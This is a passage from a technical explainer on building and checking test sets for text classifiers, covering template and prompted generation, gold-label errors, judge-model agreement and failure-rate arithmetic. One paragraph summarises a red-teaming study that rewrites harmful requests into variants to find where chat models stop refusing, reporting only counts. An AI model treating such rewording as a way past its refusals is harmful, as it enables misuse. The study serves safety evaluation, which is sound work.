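Some generators work without a hypothesis. The tool in *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2023) strips a sentence to its basic structure, then puts the optional phrases back one at a time, along with variations on them. Starting from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, it found 5,301 errors, with a reported precision of 97.5%. Someone would still have to work out what caused those errors.

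### A language model suggests and a person chooses

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, divide the work differently. Language models can write hundreds of candidate sentences quickly, but many are invalid. People are slow to write sentences and quick to see whether one is valid. Their tool, AdaTest, therefore works in a loop:

1. The tester starts with a few test items on one topic, each with an expectation such as "the answer should not be negative".
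2. AdaTest puts several of them, usually seven, into a prompt for GPT-3, which writes between 25 and 150 more.
3. The classifier labels the new items, and AdaTest sorts them by how badly they fail.
4. The tester reads only the top few, accepts the valid ones and may sort them into narrower topics.
5. The accepted items go into the next prompt.

The expectation comes from the seed items, and the tester confirms it. For example, GPT-3 suggested "I am tired of being silenced" for a topic where no sentence should count as negative. The tester rejected the sentence because "negative" would be a reasonable answer.

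In one study, ten people with a background in machine learning had eight minutes per task to find failures in either a commercial sentiment classifier or GPT-2 used for autocomplete. They used both CheckList and AdaTest, in random order, and found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. The sentiment classifier had failed only 4% and 0% of the items in earlier CheckList tests of the same topics, but participants still found many failures. For example, it classified "I really liked this place" correctly but labeled "I really like this place" neutral, an error that a past-tense template would miss.

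In a second study, 24 participants without a technical background, half progressive and half conservative, looked for harmless political statements that a commercial classifier would label toxic. They first wrote their own for five minutes, with the classifier's score updating as they typed, and then used AdaTest for ten minutes. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Since AdaTest always came second, practice may explain some of this, though Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most. Six other people then judged whether they might appropriately post the statements themselves. Statements that participants had written on behalf of the opposite political side were judged appropriate only half as often as those written for their own side, so the quality of the labels depends on who chooses the statements.

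These results are from 2022 and measure how quickly people find failures. They don't show that the failures have a common cause, and AdaTest's loop can easily move from one cause to another. One participant started with "This is not good", which the classifier rated as positive with probability 0. A few rounds later, the participant reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which it rated as positive with probability 0.94. That is a serious error, but the sentence now has "I didn't think", the past tense, food and the word "very". Anyone who started with a hypothesis about "not good" would have to write a new hypothesis and test it on new items. Choosing items because the first classifier fails on them also inflates that classifier's failure rate.

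He, Ribeiro and Khani (*Targeted Data Generation*, 2023) used a similar loop to repair classifiers. They grouped validation items from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and MNLI, picked groups with many errors, and had GPT-3 write similar items. Twelve people labelled these and kept those where their label differed from the classifier's. Retraining on the new items raised average accuracy from 81.5% to 83.6% on the two sentiment groups and from 60.6% to 65.0% on the ten MNLI groups. However, the groups weren't defined by a stated feature, so the higher accuracy doesn't show what had been wrong with the classifiers.

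### Turning generated sentences back into templates

In *TestAug*, Yang, Haque and colleagues (2022) wanted more varied test sentences than CheckList's, without a person guiding every round. They gave GPT-3 a description, such as "A negative sentiment sentence with negated positive word", and three sentences from an existing CheckList test for it to continue. After "No one enjoys that pilot" and two similar sentences, GPT-3 wrote "No one appreciates that air traffic controller."

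The new sentence takes its label from the description, so the label may be wrong if GPT-3 didn't follow the description. For entailment, GPT-3 once paired "Joe isn't at the party" with "Joe is at the party". Yang and colleagues had two annotators check 30 to 50 outputs per description. If at least 90% were valid (80% for entailment), they accepted that description's outputs without a filter. Otherwise, they collected at least 100 valid and 100 invalid examples and trained a RoBERTa classifier to remove the invalid ones.

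Next, TestAug looks for nouns, verbs and adjectives that the new sentence shares with a seed sentence. "Appreciates" came from a slot for positive verbs, so it becomes a slot again, giving the template "No one {positive verb} that air traffic controller." For sentiment, 292 seed sentences led to 3,275 new sentences, and 29 templates led to 1,441 new templates. For entailment, 150 seed sentences led to 4,976 new sentences, but Yang and colleagues hadn't implemented the template step for that task.

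They calculate that this saves at least 98% of the manual effort. The figure for sentiment is the share of all templates that are new (1,441 of 1,470), and it leaves out the hours spent judging whether outputs were valid.

To compare two test sets, Yang and colleagues retrained a classifier separately on part of each set, then tested it on held-out items pooled from both. They judged a set more useful if fewer errors remained after retraining. Comparing failure rates would be misleading, because a small set of hard items could have a higher rate than a large set that finds more errors. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the error rate on entailment was 34.7% before retraining, 23.6% after retraining on the older templates and 16.5% after retraining on TestAug's items.

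TestAug did better than the older templates for all ten classifiers, but for the four sentiment classifiers its advantage was smaller than the standard deviation of the templates' results over five repetitions. The measure also favours varied training data, because a classifier trained on both old and new phrasings is more likely to have seen something like the pooled test items. The results are therefore better evidence that GPT-3 added variety than that it found new weaknesses.

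### Generating first and explaining afterwards

In *SYNTHEVAL* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2024), the sentences come before the hypothesis. For sentiment, LLaMA 2 7B, a fairly small language model from Meta, continued text from five words taken from each of 100,000 IMDB sentences. This produced more varied results than asking for reviews from scratch.

Zhao and colleagues gave these 100,000 unlabeled sentences to the classifier under test and to LLaMA 2, which also received four solved examples. They ranked the sentences by how far the two models' probabilities differed. People then examined the top 10,000, looked for recurring phrases, suggested why the classifier failed, and wrote a labeled template for each suspected pattern. The researchers tested these suggestions by running the filled templates through the classifier. They used disagreement between the models only to find candidates,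 and people chose the final labels.

The method produced 12 sentiment patterns. One is very close to the plane sentence: "I thought this {noun} was {negative adjective}. I was wrong." SiEBERT, a RoBERTa model trained on 15 sentiment datasets, classified only 10% of these sentences correctly, compared with 57% when the adjective was positive. Zhao and colleagues describe the classifiers as highly accurate on the positive-adjective version, but the figures in their table don't fit that description.

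As with "wasn't" in the plane sentence, the classifier may be treating "wrong" as a negative word rather than ignoring the ending. That would make it more likely to misclassify the first version and less likely to misclassify the second. Endings without a negative word, such as "It turned out otherwise", would help distinguish the two explanations.

Templates also limit what this method can test. Zhao and colleagues found that classifiers often missed irony, but they couldn't write a template that produced it reliably, so irony isn't among the 12 patterns.

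### Prompting with the hypothesis itself

The most direct method is to give a language model the failure hypothesis and the desired label and ask for items. Lippmann and colleagues did something like this, though their prompt left the label to GPT-3.5. A fuller prompt for the plane hypothesis might read:

> Write ten messages of one or two sentences from customers of airlines, hotels and restaurants. In each, the writer expected something very bad and describes it with a strongly negative word. The rest of the message makes clear that this expectation was wrong. The correct label is "positive or neutral", and "negative" must be clearly incorrect. Do not use any positive adjective or verb, and do not write "but it wasn't". Use a different subject, sentence structure and way of reversing the expectation each time. After each message, list the negative word and the words that reverse it.

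Asking for "one or two sentences" in the prompt keeps the test items similar to the classifier's normal input. For entailment, the prompt must also ask for a premise and a hypothesis sentence in separate fields. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-3 wrote malformed pairs more often when the examples in the prompt were not in brackets. Current models handle formats far better, but a program still has to be able to read the output.

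If the first classifier learned from film reviews and the new sentences are about tax law, a failure could come from the unfamiliar vocabulary rather than the hypothesized weakness. It makes sense to start with subjects close to the classifier's training text, then widen the range to test how far the weakness extends.

The tester should choose the label before generation, because otherwise the model may generate a sentence and then a justification for whatever label seems to fit it. For a two-label sentiment classifier, a positive test sentence has to be clearly positive, but an obviously positive word would give the answer away. One possible compromise is "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't, and I've booked with them again."

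The prompt has to specify which features must be absent as well as which must be present. Without the ban on positive words, a model would probably write endings like "but it was fantastic". Listing the relevant words after each message makes missing features easier to spot, though the list can be wrong.

The prompt specifies which features of the sentences should vary, because "make them varied" is too vague. The control sentences need to vary in the same ways. If the test sentences are long and informal while the controls are short and stiff, a difference in failure rate could come from style rather than the hypothesized weakness.

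A language model may need more than a good description to write good test items. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write questions and edits for two reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. The instructions that had worked for human writers gave poor results. Edits that changed what a negation applied to came out better when the model worked in small steps. It first identified what was being negated, then wrote a question with that as its answer, and then edited the sentence so that the answer changed.

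They also generated eight questions for each passage and kept the first one that passed several automatic checks. One prompt for questions about quantities produced valid questions for all 16 passages in one test, but only 88.7% of its questions were valid in a sample of 100, so 16 good items seems too few to approve a prompt. Adding a list of reasoning types improved the quantity questions but made the negation questions much worse, so a prompt that works for one hypothesis may need rewriting for the next.

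### What newer systems do differently

In the older tools, people usually supplied the description, the seeds or the templates. *AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives those jobs to a language model as well. The prompt provides the setting, defines terms such as "template" and "label", describes the kind of sentences wanted and sets the output format. The model also scores its own templates for fluency and returns only those with at least 9.5 out of 10. CheckList then fills the slots in the templates, a second kind of model varies some of the words, and several classifiers vote on whether each label is right.

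*BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) tests sentiment classifiers for social bias, using pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. One prompt generates the initial sentences, another swaps the group, and separate prompts vary the vocabulary, the grammar and the situation. Splitting the work this way makes it easier to see which step introduced a mistake.

*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) describes a system that optimises prompts for AI programs in general, not text classifiers specifically, and stores failures for later use. A language model groups the failures by mechanism, regardless of topic or wording. Each group's description must be good enough for a generator to produce more failures of that kind without seeing the original example.

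That requirement would be a useful check on any failure hypothesis. If a model can write suitable sentences from the hypothesis alone, the hypothesis is probably worded clearly enough. Leaving out the plane sentence also prevents the model from copying it and changing the noun.

### The running examples in three methods

The sentences in this table are invented. The middle row shows a choice a tester might make between two suggestions in an AdaTest-style loop.

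| Method | Reversed expectation | Swapped roles |
|---|---|---|
| Template | "I was sure the hotel would be dreadful, but it wasn't." | "The nurse paid the baker." / "The baker paid the nurse." |
| Suggestions and selection | Keep: "I went in expecting a dreadful talk and didn't get one." Reject: "I expected a dreadful talk, but it was brilliant." | Keep: "The tenant sued the landlord." / "The landlord sued the tenant." Reject: "The tenant argued with the landlord." / "The landlord argued with the tenant." |
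| Direct prompt | "All week I pictured a horrendous night at the hostel. No such night came." | "After the hearing, the intern emailed the senator." / "After the hearing, the senator emailed the intern." |

The first template could be "{opening} the {thing} would be {negative adjective}, but it wasn't." Three openings, ten things and eight adjectives give 240 sentences, all labeled "positive or neutral". Replacing the adjectives with eight positive ones gives 240 more sentences, like the one about the wonderful plane.

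Ten people and six verbs give 540 pairs with swapped roles, because there are 90 ways to choose two different people in order. All of them get the label "not entailment", so one verb that works in both directions, like "met", would make that label wrong for 90 pairs.

The tester rejects the "brilliant" sentence because a classifier can get it right by relying on the last word. In the rejected pair about arguing, "entailment" may well be correct, because if the tenant argued with the landlord, the landlord presumably argued with the tenant.

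The prompted items are the least repetitive but also the hardest to control. "No such night came" reverses the expectation without "but" or "wasn't". If a classifier fails on the hostel sentence, the cause could be the unusual ending. The tester would want several other endings, plus a control that keeps the first sentence and confirms the expectation.

### How the methods compare

None of these papers runs all the methods on the same hypothesis, so this comparison relies on their designs and printed examples.

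| Method | Control over wording | Naturalness | Variety | Fidelity to the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckList templates | Very high | Often stiff | Many words, few sentence patterns | High if the lists and label are right |
| ALiCT specifications | High for the added phrases | Uneven, sometimes ungrammatical | High, except for the added phrases | Depends on whether the rule works for each sentence |
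| AdaTest | A person accepts or rejects items | Good | High | Can move towards other failures |
| TestAug | Limited to the description and seeds | Fairly good | Better than the seeds, but close to them | Needs a validity check |
| SynthEval | Low at first, high in the final templates | Good at first, then stiff | Wide search, narrow final test | High for patterns that fit a template |
| Direct prompting | Depends on the prompt | Usually good | High if the prompt asks for it in detail | Needs a check of each item |

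Templates are especially good for minimal pairs, where only one word should change. They are weak evidence about scope, because a classifier might fail on the template's phrasing and on little else. Prompted sentences are generally better evidence about scope but less suited to minimal pairs. A sensible test would use a template to see whether the suspected word matters and prompted sentences to see whether the failure also occurs in other phrasings. If the classifier fails only on the template, the hypothesis needs a narrower scope.

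### How generators drift away from the hypothesis

Language models often produce the most familiar version of what the prompt describes. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B nearly the same instructions as SNLI's human writers. For a premise about two women hiking in the wilderness, GPT-4 wrote the contradiction "Two women are swimming in a pool." It used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs.

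BERT classifiers given only the hypothesis sentences reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the generated datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI, so the generated items were easy to answer without reading the premise. Some of the words that indicated the label, including "There" and "Someone", may have come from the examples in the prompt. Checking the labels would not have revealed the problem, since Proebsting and Poliak agreed with all of GPT-4's contradiction labels in a manual check of 100 premises.

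The generators in that study are old by now, but stock phrases are easy to miss when each sentence looks fine by itself. A test of complete word overlap couldn't use the pool sentence, because "swimming" and "pool" don't appear in the premise. Other kinds of drift are less obvious. Suppose a model has to write pairs in which overlap is misleading (the pairs here are invented):

- "The chef cooked the meal." / "The chef did not cook the meal." The overlap is high, but "not" gives away the contradiction.
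- "The dog chased the ball." / "The ball chased the dog." The roles have changed places, but a classifier could reject the hypothesis sentence because balls don't chase dogs.
- "The dog chased the cat." / "The cat chased the dog." Both sentences are plausible, so the classifier has to notice who did what.

A classifier that relies on overlap might still get the first two right because of the extra clue. If most generated pairs contained such a clue, the tester could wrongly conclude that the weakness didn't exist.

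Gill and colleagues found a similar problem with test difficulty. In their user study, language researchers generally preferred GPT-4 Turbo's edits to human ones because the model's edits followed the guidelines better, which Gill and colleagues attribute to their simplicity. But the human versions were harder for the various models tested and ranked them differently. An easy test can therefore affect how two classifiers compare, as well as the failure rate of each.

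Later rewriting can also remove the feature or add a new one. BTC-SAM's prompts asked for a sentence about a man who was a leader, but one result described a CEO without mentioning a man. Swapping the group changed nothing, so the system could detect the mistake and discard the sentence. The prompt for grammatical variety turned a sentence about an engineer's award into the passive, as intended, but also added "showcasing his exceptional skills in the field". This extra praise is a more awkward problem because it could change a sentiment classifier's answer for reasons unrelated to grammar.

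Kardkovács and colleagues also found that 78% to 93% of the initial sentences were positive, and later prompted for equal numbers of positive and negative ones. The same tendency would be a problem when testing the plane hypothesis. A model that tends to write positive text is likely to end a story about low expectations with "and we loved it", which lets the classifier label the story correctly without accounting for the reversal.

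Counting words and phrases catches some of this before any classifier runs. If a third of the reversed-expectation sentences contain "pleasantly surprised", the set mostly tests that phrase. Another check is to write twenty items by hand from the same hypothesis and compare the first classifier's failure rates on the handwritten and generated sets. If it fails on most of the handwritten items but few of the generated ones, the generated set may lack the difficulty the hypothesis describes.

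## Whether the generated labels are correct

A failure rate is only as accurate as the gold labels used to compute it. If a tester labels a sentence "positive", an answer of "neutral" counts as a failure even if "neutral" is the better label. Such errors are more likely with generated sentences than with existing datasets, because often nobody has read the generated sentences one by one.

### Four grounds for a gold label

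The rule that generates a sentence can also determine its label, as in a CheckList template. People can vote on the label, as in SNLI. A trained classifier can check whether examples are valid, as in TestAug, which filters them with a RoBERTa model trained on examples that people had marked as valid or invalid. A judge model can also read each item and choose a label. Testers often combine these methods, which produce different kinds of errors.

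| Ground | What has to be true | How it usually goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | The rule fits every sentence it produces | One bad rule or word mislabels a whole batch |
| Human votes | Voters understand the task and mostly agree | Careless voters, too few votes, or two fair readings |
| Validity classifier | New items resemble the ones people marked | It may share a shortcut with the classifier under test |
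| Judge model | The judge reads the item as a careful person would | Several judges make the same mistake |

Ribeiro and colleagues' list of CheckList items includes "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." with the label "negative". This is probably a misprint, because BERT and RoBERTa failed fewer than 4% of the items in that test, and they would have failed far more if all such sentences had been labelled negative. But the software would not stop a tester from running a template whose rule assigned that wrong label.

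### Negated adjectives

CheckList labels "It isn't a lousy customer service" as "positive or neutral". The grammar is odd, but the label matches how people read such phrases. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024), 78 people rated phrases like "not bad" on a scale between two opposites. Negation moved the ratings towards the opposite adjective, but they stayed nearer the middle than ratings of that adjective alone, and they varied more. The feedback participants received on their ratings could have taught them this pattern, but another 55 people produced it without feedback.

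If human voters could choose only "positive" or "negative" for this sentence, most would presumably choose "positive". That would become the gold label, and "neutral" would be wrongly marked as an error. A judge model given the same two options would have the same problem. The tester has to decide which answers to accept before collecting labels from people or a model.

CheckList is stricter about negated praise. It labels "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" as negative, although the pilot may have been average. *Face Management and Negative Strengthening* uses the example "John is not kind" to explain why such sentences are usually read as negative. Literally, the sentence covers everything from indifferent to mean. Listeners often infer that John is rather mean, but the speaker can cancel that inference by adding that he isn't mean either.

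For the control sentence "I thought the plane would be wonderful, but it wasn't", "negative" is the natural answer, but a classifier that answers "neutral" hasn't ignored the ending. If the tester accepts "neutral" in the version with "awful" but rejects it in the version with "wonderful", some of the difference in failure rates will come from the scoring.

### Strict logic and ordinary implication

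Entailment has a similar problem with words like "some". Most people would infer from "Jo ate some of the cake" that Jo didn't eat all of it. But a speaker can add "In fact, Jo ate all of it" without contradiction, so the inference isn't logically valid. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020) uses this example to separate literal meaning from implied meaning, which give different gold labels.

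| Hypothesis sentence | Strict logic | Ordinary implication |
|---|---|---|
| "Jo didn't eat all of the cake." | Neutral | Entailment |
| "Jo ate all of the cake." | Neutral | Contradiction |
| "Jo ate at least a little of the cake." | Entailment | Entailment |

The correct label can also depend on context. *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs* (2024) discusses how people read "Some students passed the exam" differently depending on the question it answers. If the question was whether all the students passed, "some" means "not all". If it was whether any passed, the same reply leaves open that everyone did. Test pairs usually don't include such a question.

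MNLI's definition of entailment uses the phrase "necessarily true", which favours strict logic. But the people who vote on labels are ordinary readers with short instructions, so the same pair can get one gold label by construction and another by voting, even if everyone is careful. A classifier that has learned one convention will then fail systematically on items labelled by the other, which looks just like a weakness. Testers can avoid this by leaving out the word "some", by accepting both labels (as McCoy and colleagues do for the judge and the lawyer), or by stating the convention to the generator, the voters and any prompted classifier.

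### Items without a single right answer

Some disagreements remain even when everyone has the same instructions. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MNLI on which only three of the original five voters had agreed. These pairs are part of the ChaosNLI dataset.

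To guard against carelessness, Nie and colleagues first required workers to label five easy pairs correctly, and about 40% failed. After that, roughly one pair in ten had a known answer, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on those pairs fell below 75%.

Two of the SNLI pairs show different kinds of disagreement. In one, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the hypothesis sentence is "A woman is listening to music." In the other, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis sentence describes the person as "falling to safety".

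| Pair | Original five votes | 100 new votes |
|---|---|---|
| Headphones | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |
| Parachute | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |

The original voters missed the right answer for the headphones pair, but more votes were enough to find it. More votes don't help with the parachute pair. It still received a gold label because five people choosing between two labels always produce a majority, but another five could easily have chosen the other label.

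The new majority label differed from the old gold label for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. These figures are high because of how Nie and colleagues chose the pairs. The changed labels make up about 4% of the full SNLI development set and about 5% of the full MNLI set.

They also tested BERT, RoBERTa and several similar encoders. Accuracy was around 90% on the pairs with the most human agreement and around 50% on those with the least, and the classifiers' shared mistakes were mostly on pairs that people disagreed on. So two classifiers can miss the same item because it has no good answer, even if they share no weakness that you could state as a failure hypothesis.

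In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate annotation mistakes from legitimate differences. Annotators labelled 500 MNLI pairs with a reason for each label, then judged whether each label and its reason made sense together. This produced 1,933 explanations and 7,732 judgements. GPT-4 found the mistakes better than the other automatic systems did, but not as well as people. Asking for a one-line reason would add little extra work to most label checks, and it helps to tell a misreading from a second valid reading.

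### Which judge models agree with people

Human votes are slow and expensive, so testers increasingly use judge models. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested which models judge well when a generator has edited a text to change its label. They used two prompting methods to have five generators from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families rewrite news articles, SST-2 sentences and SNLI pairs. Fifteen judge models labelled the rewrites, and 90 native English speakers labelled samples of 45, with at least two people for each.

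Wang and colleagues measured the label flip rate, the share of rewrites whose new label differs from the original. For each relation between generator and judge, they counted how often the judge's flip rate was closest to the human rate and how often it was furthest away, then divided the first count by the second.

| Judge's relation to the generator | Closest ÷ furthest |
|---|---|
| Different family, not fine-tuned on the dataset | 2.17 |
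| Same architecture, trained on a stronger model's outputs | 0.83 |
| Different family, fine-tuned on the dataset | 0.54 |

The study also tested judges that were the same model as the generator or from its family, but independent judges without fine-tuning agreed best with people. The poor result for fine-tuned judges is more surprising, because BERT and RoBERTa were among the most accurate models on the original datasets. Perhaps they had learned shortcuts that stop working once someone edits the text. A judge fine-tuned on SNLI is even less suitable for testing SNLI classifiers, because it may have learned the same weakness.

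Even the best judges differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points, and whether the judges' figures were higher or lower depended on the task. When Qwen2.5-7B rewrote SST-2 sentences with one of the methods, people found that 62% of the labels had changed, while judges found that 84% to 88% had. For its SNLI rewrites, people found 100% and judges found 56% to 72%.

The human figure for SNLI was 100% for every generator and both methods, which is hard to believe. Wang and colleagues suspect that participants reacted to the inserted keywords. Agreement between participants was also only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (explained below). Flip rates are only totals, so a judge and a group of people could both report 60% while disagreeing about which rewrites changed the label. With three possible labels, a changed label also isn't necessarily the intended one. These results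 are fairly weak evidence for using an independent judge without fine-tuning, though the advice is sensible.

### Requiring every judge to agree

Another option is to use several judges and keep an item only if they all agree. *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that retrains classifiers on their own failures. Llama 4 Scout writes a hypothesis sentence for a given premise and intended label. The system keeps the pair only if a RoBERTa classifier gets it wrong and three judge models then all choose the intended label. It sorts the remaining pairs into groups called failure modes, and a small network trained as a contextual bandit picks which groups to retrain on, learning from how much its earlier picks helped.

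| Judges | Items kept | SNLI accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 16,147 | 91.02% |
| Gemma and Qwen3 32B | 9,312 | 91.49% |
| Gemma, Qwen3 and Phi-4 | 6,438 | 92.13% |

Kazoom and colleagues take the rising accuracy as support for the three-judge rule. But retraining without any judges, in what appears to be the same setup, gave 91.55% accuracy, slightly higher than with one or two judges. Nobody checked the labels by hand, so it's unknown how many of the 9,709 items that the second and third judges removed had wrong labels.

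Some of the discarded pairs may have been the most useful items in the set. For example, "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse" are correctly labelled "not entailment", but if one judge relies on word overlap, it will answer "entailment" and the rule will discard the pair. The remaining pairs are those where word overlap doesn't mislead the judges, so they probably won't mislead a similar classifier either.

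Suppose that 1,000 items all have correct labels and the second classifier gets 100 of them wrong. A judge with similar weaknesses gets 80 of those wrong, plus 20 others. Discarding the 100 items the judge gets wrong leaves 900 items with 20 failures, so the classifier's measured failure rate drops from 10% to 2.2%. Each extra judge can remove more failures. This problem is most likely to matter when the second classifier is a prompted language model, and the only way to notice it is to have a person read some of the discarded items.

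Unanimous judges can also be wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 of ChaosNLI's MNLI pairs to nine language models from seven families. All nine chose the same label for 319 pairs, and for 9.1% of those pairs, that label differed from the majority of the 100 human votes. If the models' errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

Kohli converts the overlap in errors into an effective number of judges:

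effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Using different companies' models didn't solve the problem, since the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the correlation slightly worse.

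ChaosNLI is a harsh test because some of these "errors" are defensible readings of ambiguous pairs. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. The models are also no longer the newest. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 in their main set of ten judges, making the set equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models. They recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes they share.

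### Wrong labels collect among the failures

A good classifier usually gives the right answer on a mislabelled item and is marked wrong for it, so wrong labels are far more common among its failures than among the test items as a whole. A tester who checks a random sample of items and finds that 94% have correct labels therefore can't conclude that about 94% of the failures are real.

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, measured how often edited reviews kept their original sentiment. Participants were told to replace individual words in IMDB reviews so that a RoBERTa classifier changed its answer but the sentiment stayed the same. Other people then rated the edited reviews. The sentiment was unchanged in 90% of the reviews that didn't fool the classifier, but in only 58% of those that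 did, so many of the apparent errors may have been correct responses to a change in sentiment.

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) provides a more extreme case. It tests whether general language models (Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) refuse harmful requests, so its numbers don't carry over directly to text classifiers. The researchers made 1,836 variants of 97 harmful requests and looked for cases where a model refused the original but complied with a variant. A majority vote of three automatic classifiers flagged 312 such cases.

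Three researchers then checked whether each of the 312 flagged variants kept the harmful intent. Unless a variant had clearly lost it, they also checked whether the model had really complied. Only 19 variants (6.1%) passed both checks. Based on the paper's counts of eligible variants, this lowers the apparent failure rate from 9.1% to 0.6%.

In a separate sample of 150 variants, 89.3% kept the original intent, but only 28.2% of the flagged variants did. Repeating the test wouldn't have exposed the problem, because when Moshood and colleagues reran the flagged variants, the automatic classifiers again counted about 80% of the answers as compliance.

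### The arithmetic for two labels

With two labels, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a classifier's true failure rate is 5%, and 6% of the gold labels are wrong, independently of the classifier's errors. In a set of 1,000 items:

- 940 have correct labels. The classifier gets 5% of them wrong, which gives 47 real failures.
- 60 have wrong labels. The classifier answers 95% of them correctly, which gives 57 false failures.
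- On the other 3 mislabelled items, the classifier makes the same mistake as the label, so the score sheet counts them as correct.

The observed failure rate is (47 + 57) / 1,000 = 10.4%, about twice the true rate. Only 47 of the 104 flagged failures are real, or about 45%. In general, if f is the true failure rate and w is the share of wrong labels,

observed rate = f(1 − w) + (1 − f)w

The damage depends heavily on how often the classifier really fails. With w still at 6%:

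| True failure rate | Observed failure rate | Share of flagged failures that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 14% |
| 5% | 10.4% | 45% |
| 20% | 23.6% | 80% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 94% |
| 85% | 80.8% | 99% |

So a few wrong labels matter a great deal when a classifier fails only occasionally, as is often true of current classifiers, but hardly matter when it fails on most of the test items, as many did on the plane sentences.

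Correcting the labels themselves is better than correcting the observed rate with the rearranged formula, f = (observed rate − w) / (1 − 2w), because w is itself an estimate. If people check 300 randomly chosen items and find 18 wrong labels, the 95% range for w is roughly 3.3% to 8.7%. With an observed rate of 10.4%, the true rate could then be anywhere from 2.1% to 7.6%, even before allowing for chance in the observed rate.

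The independence assumption is also optimistic, because a sentence that confuses the generator may confuse the classifier in the same way. The wrong label and the wrong answer would then match, and the error would not be counted. More real errors would be missed than if the mistakes were independent, and the observed error rate could even be too low.

### How wrong labels imitate transfer

Suppose two classifiers answer every item on the same test correctly. Both are marked wrong on the same 6% of items, the ones with wrong labels. In a set of 1,000, they share 60 failures, whereas two classifiers that each failed on a random 6% would share about 4. A tester who looked only at the scores would conclude that failures transfer perfectly between the two classifiers, even though neither has a weakness.

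The same thing happens with more realistic classifiers. Let both have a true failure rate of 5%, with errors unrelated to each other's. Each has 104 observed failures, and they share about 56:

- about 54 mislabelled items that both answer correctly (60 × 0.95 × 0.95)
- about 2 correctly labelled items that both get wrong (940 × 0.05 × 0.05)

The second classifier therefore seems to fail on 54% of the 104 items that the first one failed on, although its true failure rate on them is 5%. The tester can easily miss this because filtering on failure leaves only those 104 items, 57 of which have wrong labels.

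Testing a third or fourth classifier doesn't correct for wrong labels, because good classifiers will all "fail" on the mislabelled items, and each additional failure makes the weakness look more universal. When several strong classifiers agree on a label that differs from the gold label, the gold label is the first thing to check, although Kohli's results are a reminder that the classifiers could all still be wrong.

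### A checking protocol

The studies above suggest a fairly simple procedure.

1. **Write down the labelling rule.** It should cover which answers count as correct for phrases like "not lousy", and whether "some" implies "not all". Voters and judge models need the same rule.

2. **Collect blind human labels before running the classifiers.** At least two people label each item from the text alone, without seeing the intended label, a judge's verdict or another person's answer. Test and control items should be in random order. A set of a few hundred prompted sentences is small enough to check in full. For templates, people can check every word list and a sample of the finished sentences. It also helps to mix in some items with known answers, as Nie and colleagues did, to catch voters who have misunderstood the task.

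3. **Offer "unclear" as an answer.** Without it, people have to guess, and the guesses look like ordinary votes. Moshood and colleagues allowed it and recorded 47 flagged variants whose intent was unclear, plus 18 on which the three researchers reached no consensus, about a fifth of the total. Unclear items should stay out of the main failure rate, but the tester should report how many there were and what the rate would be with them included.

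4. **Report agreement, corrected for chance.** Cohen's kappa does this for two people: it is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two people agree on 90% of items and each uses two labels equally often, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.8. If each calls 90% of the items "valid", chance agreement is 82%, and the same 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. Fleiss' kappa is a similar statistic for three or more people. Moshood and colleagues had a value of 0.557 for the flagged cases, so even careful researchers disagreed fairly often. A low kappa on one kind of item may mean that the labelling rule is vague there.

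5. **Audit passes as well as failures.** If people couldn't check every item in step 2, they should now read all the failures of both classifiers, mixed with a random sample of passes so that they can't tell which is which. Checking only the failures removes the wrong labels that counted against a classifier and leaves the ones that counted in its favour. Moshood and colleagues checked only flagged cases by hand, and acknowledge that they may have missed real failures among the rest. If 200 randomly chosen passes contain no wrong labels, the share among all passes is probably below 1.5%. Any corrected label then applies to both classifiers, and the tester recalculates both failure rates.

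## Whether only the intended feature was changed

Even when every gold label is right, a tester may not know why a classifier's answer changed between two sentences. If an edit altered two things, either could be the cause. Testers therefore aim for a minimal change, which alters only the feature named in the failure hypothesis. If the answer then changes, that feature is the likely cause.

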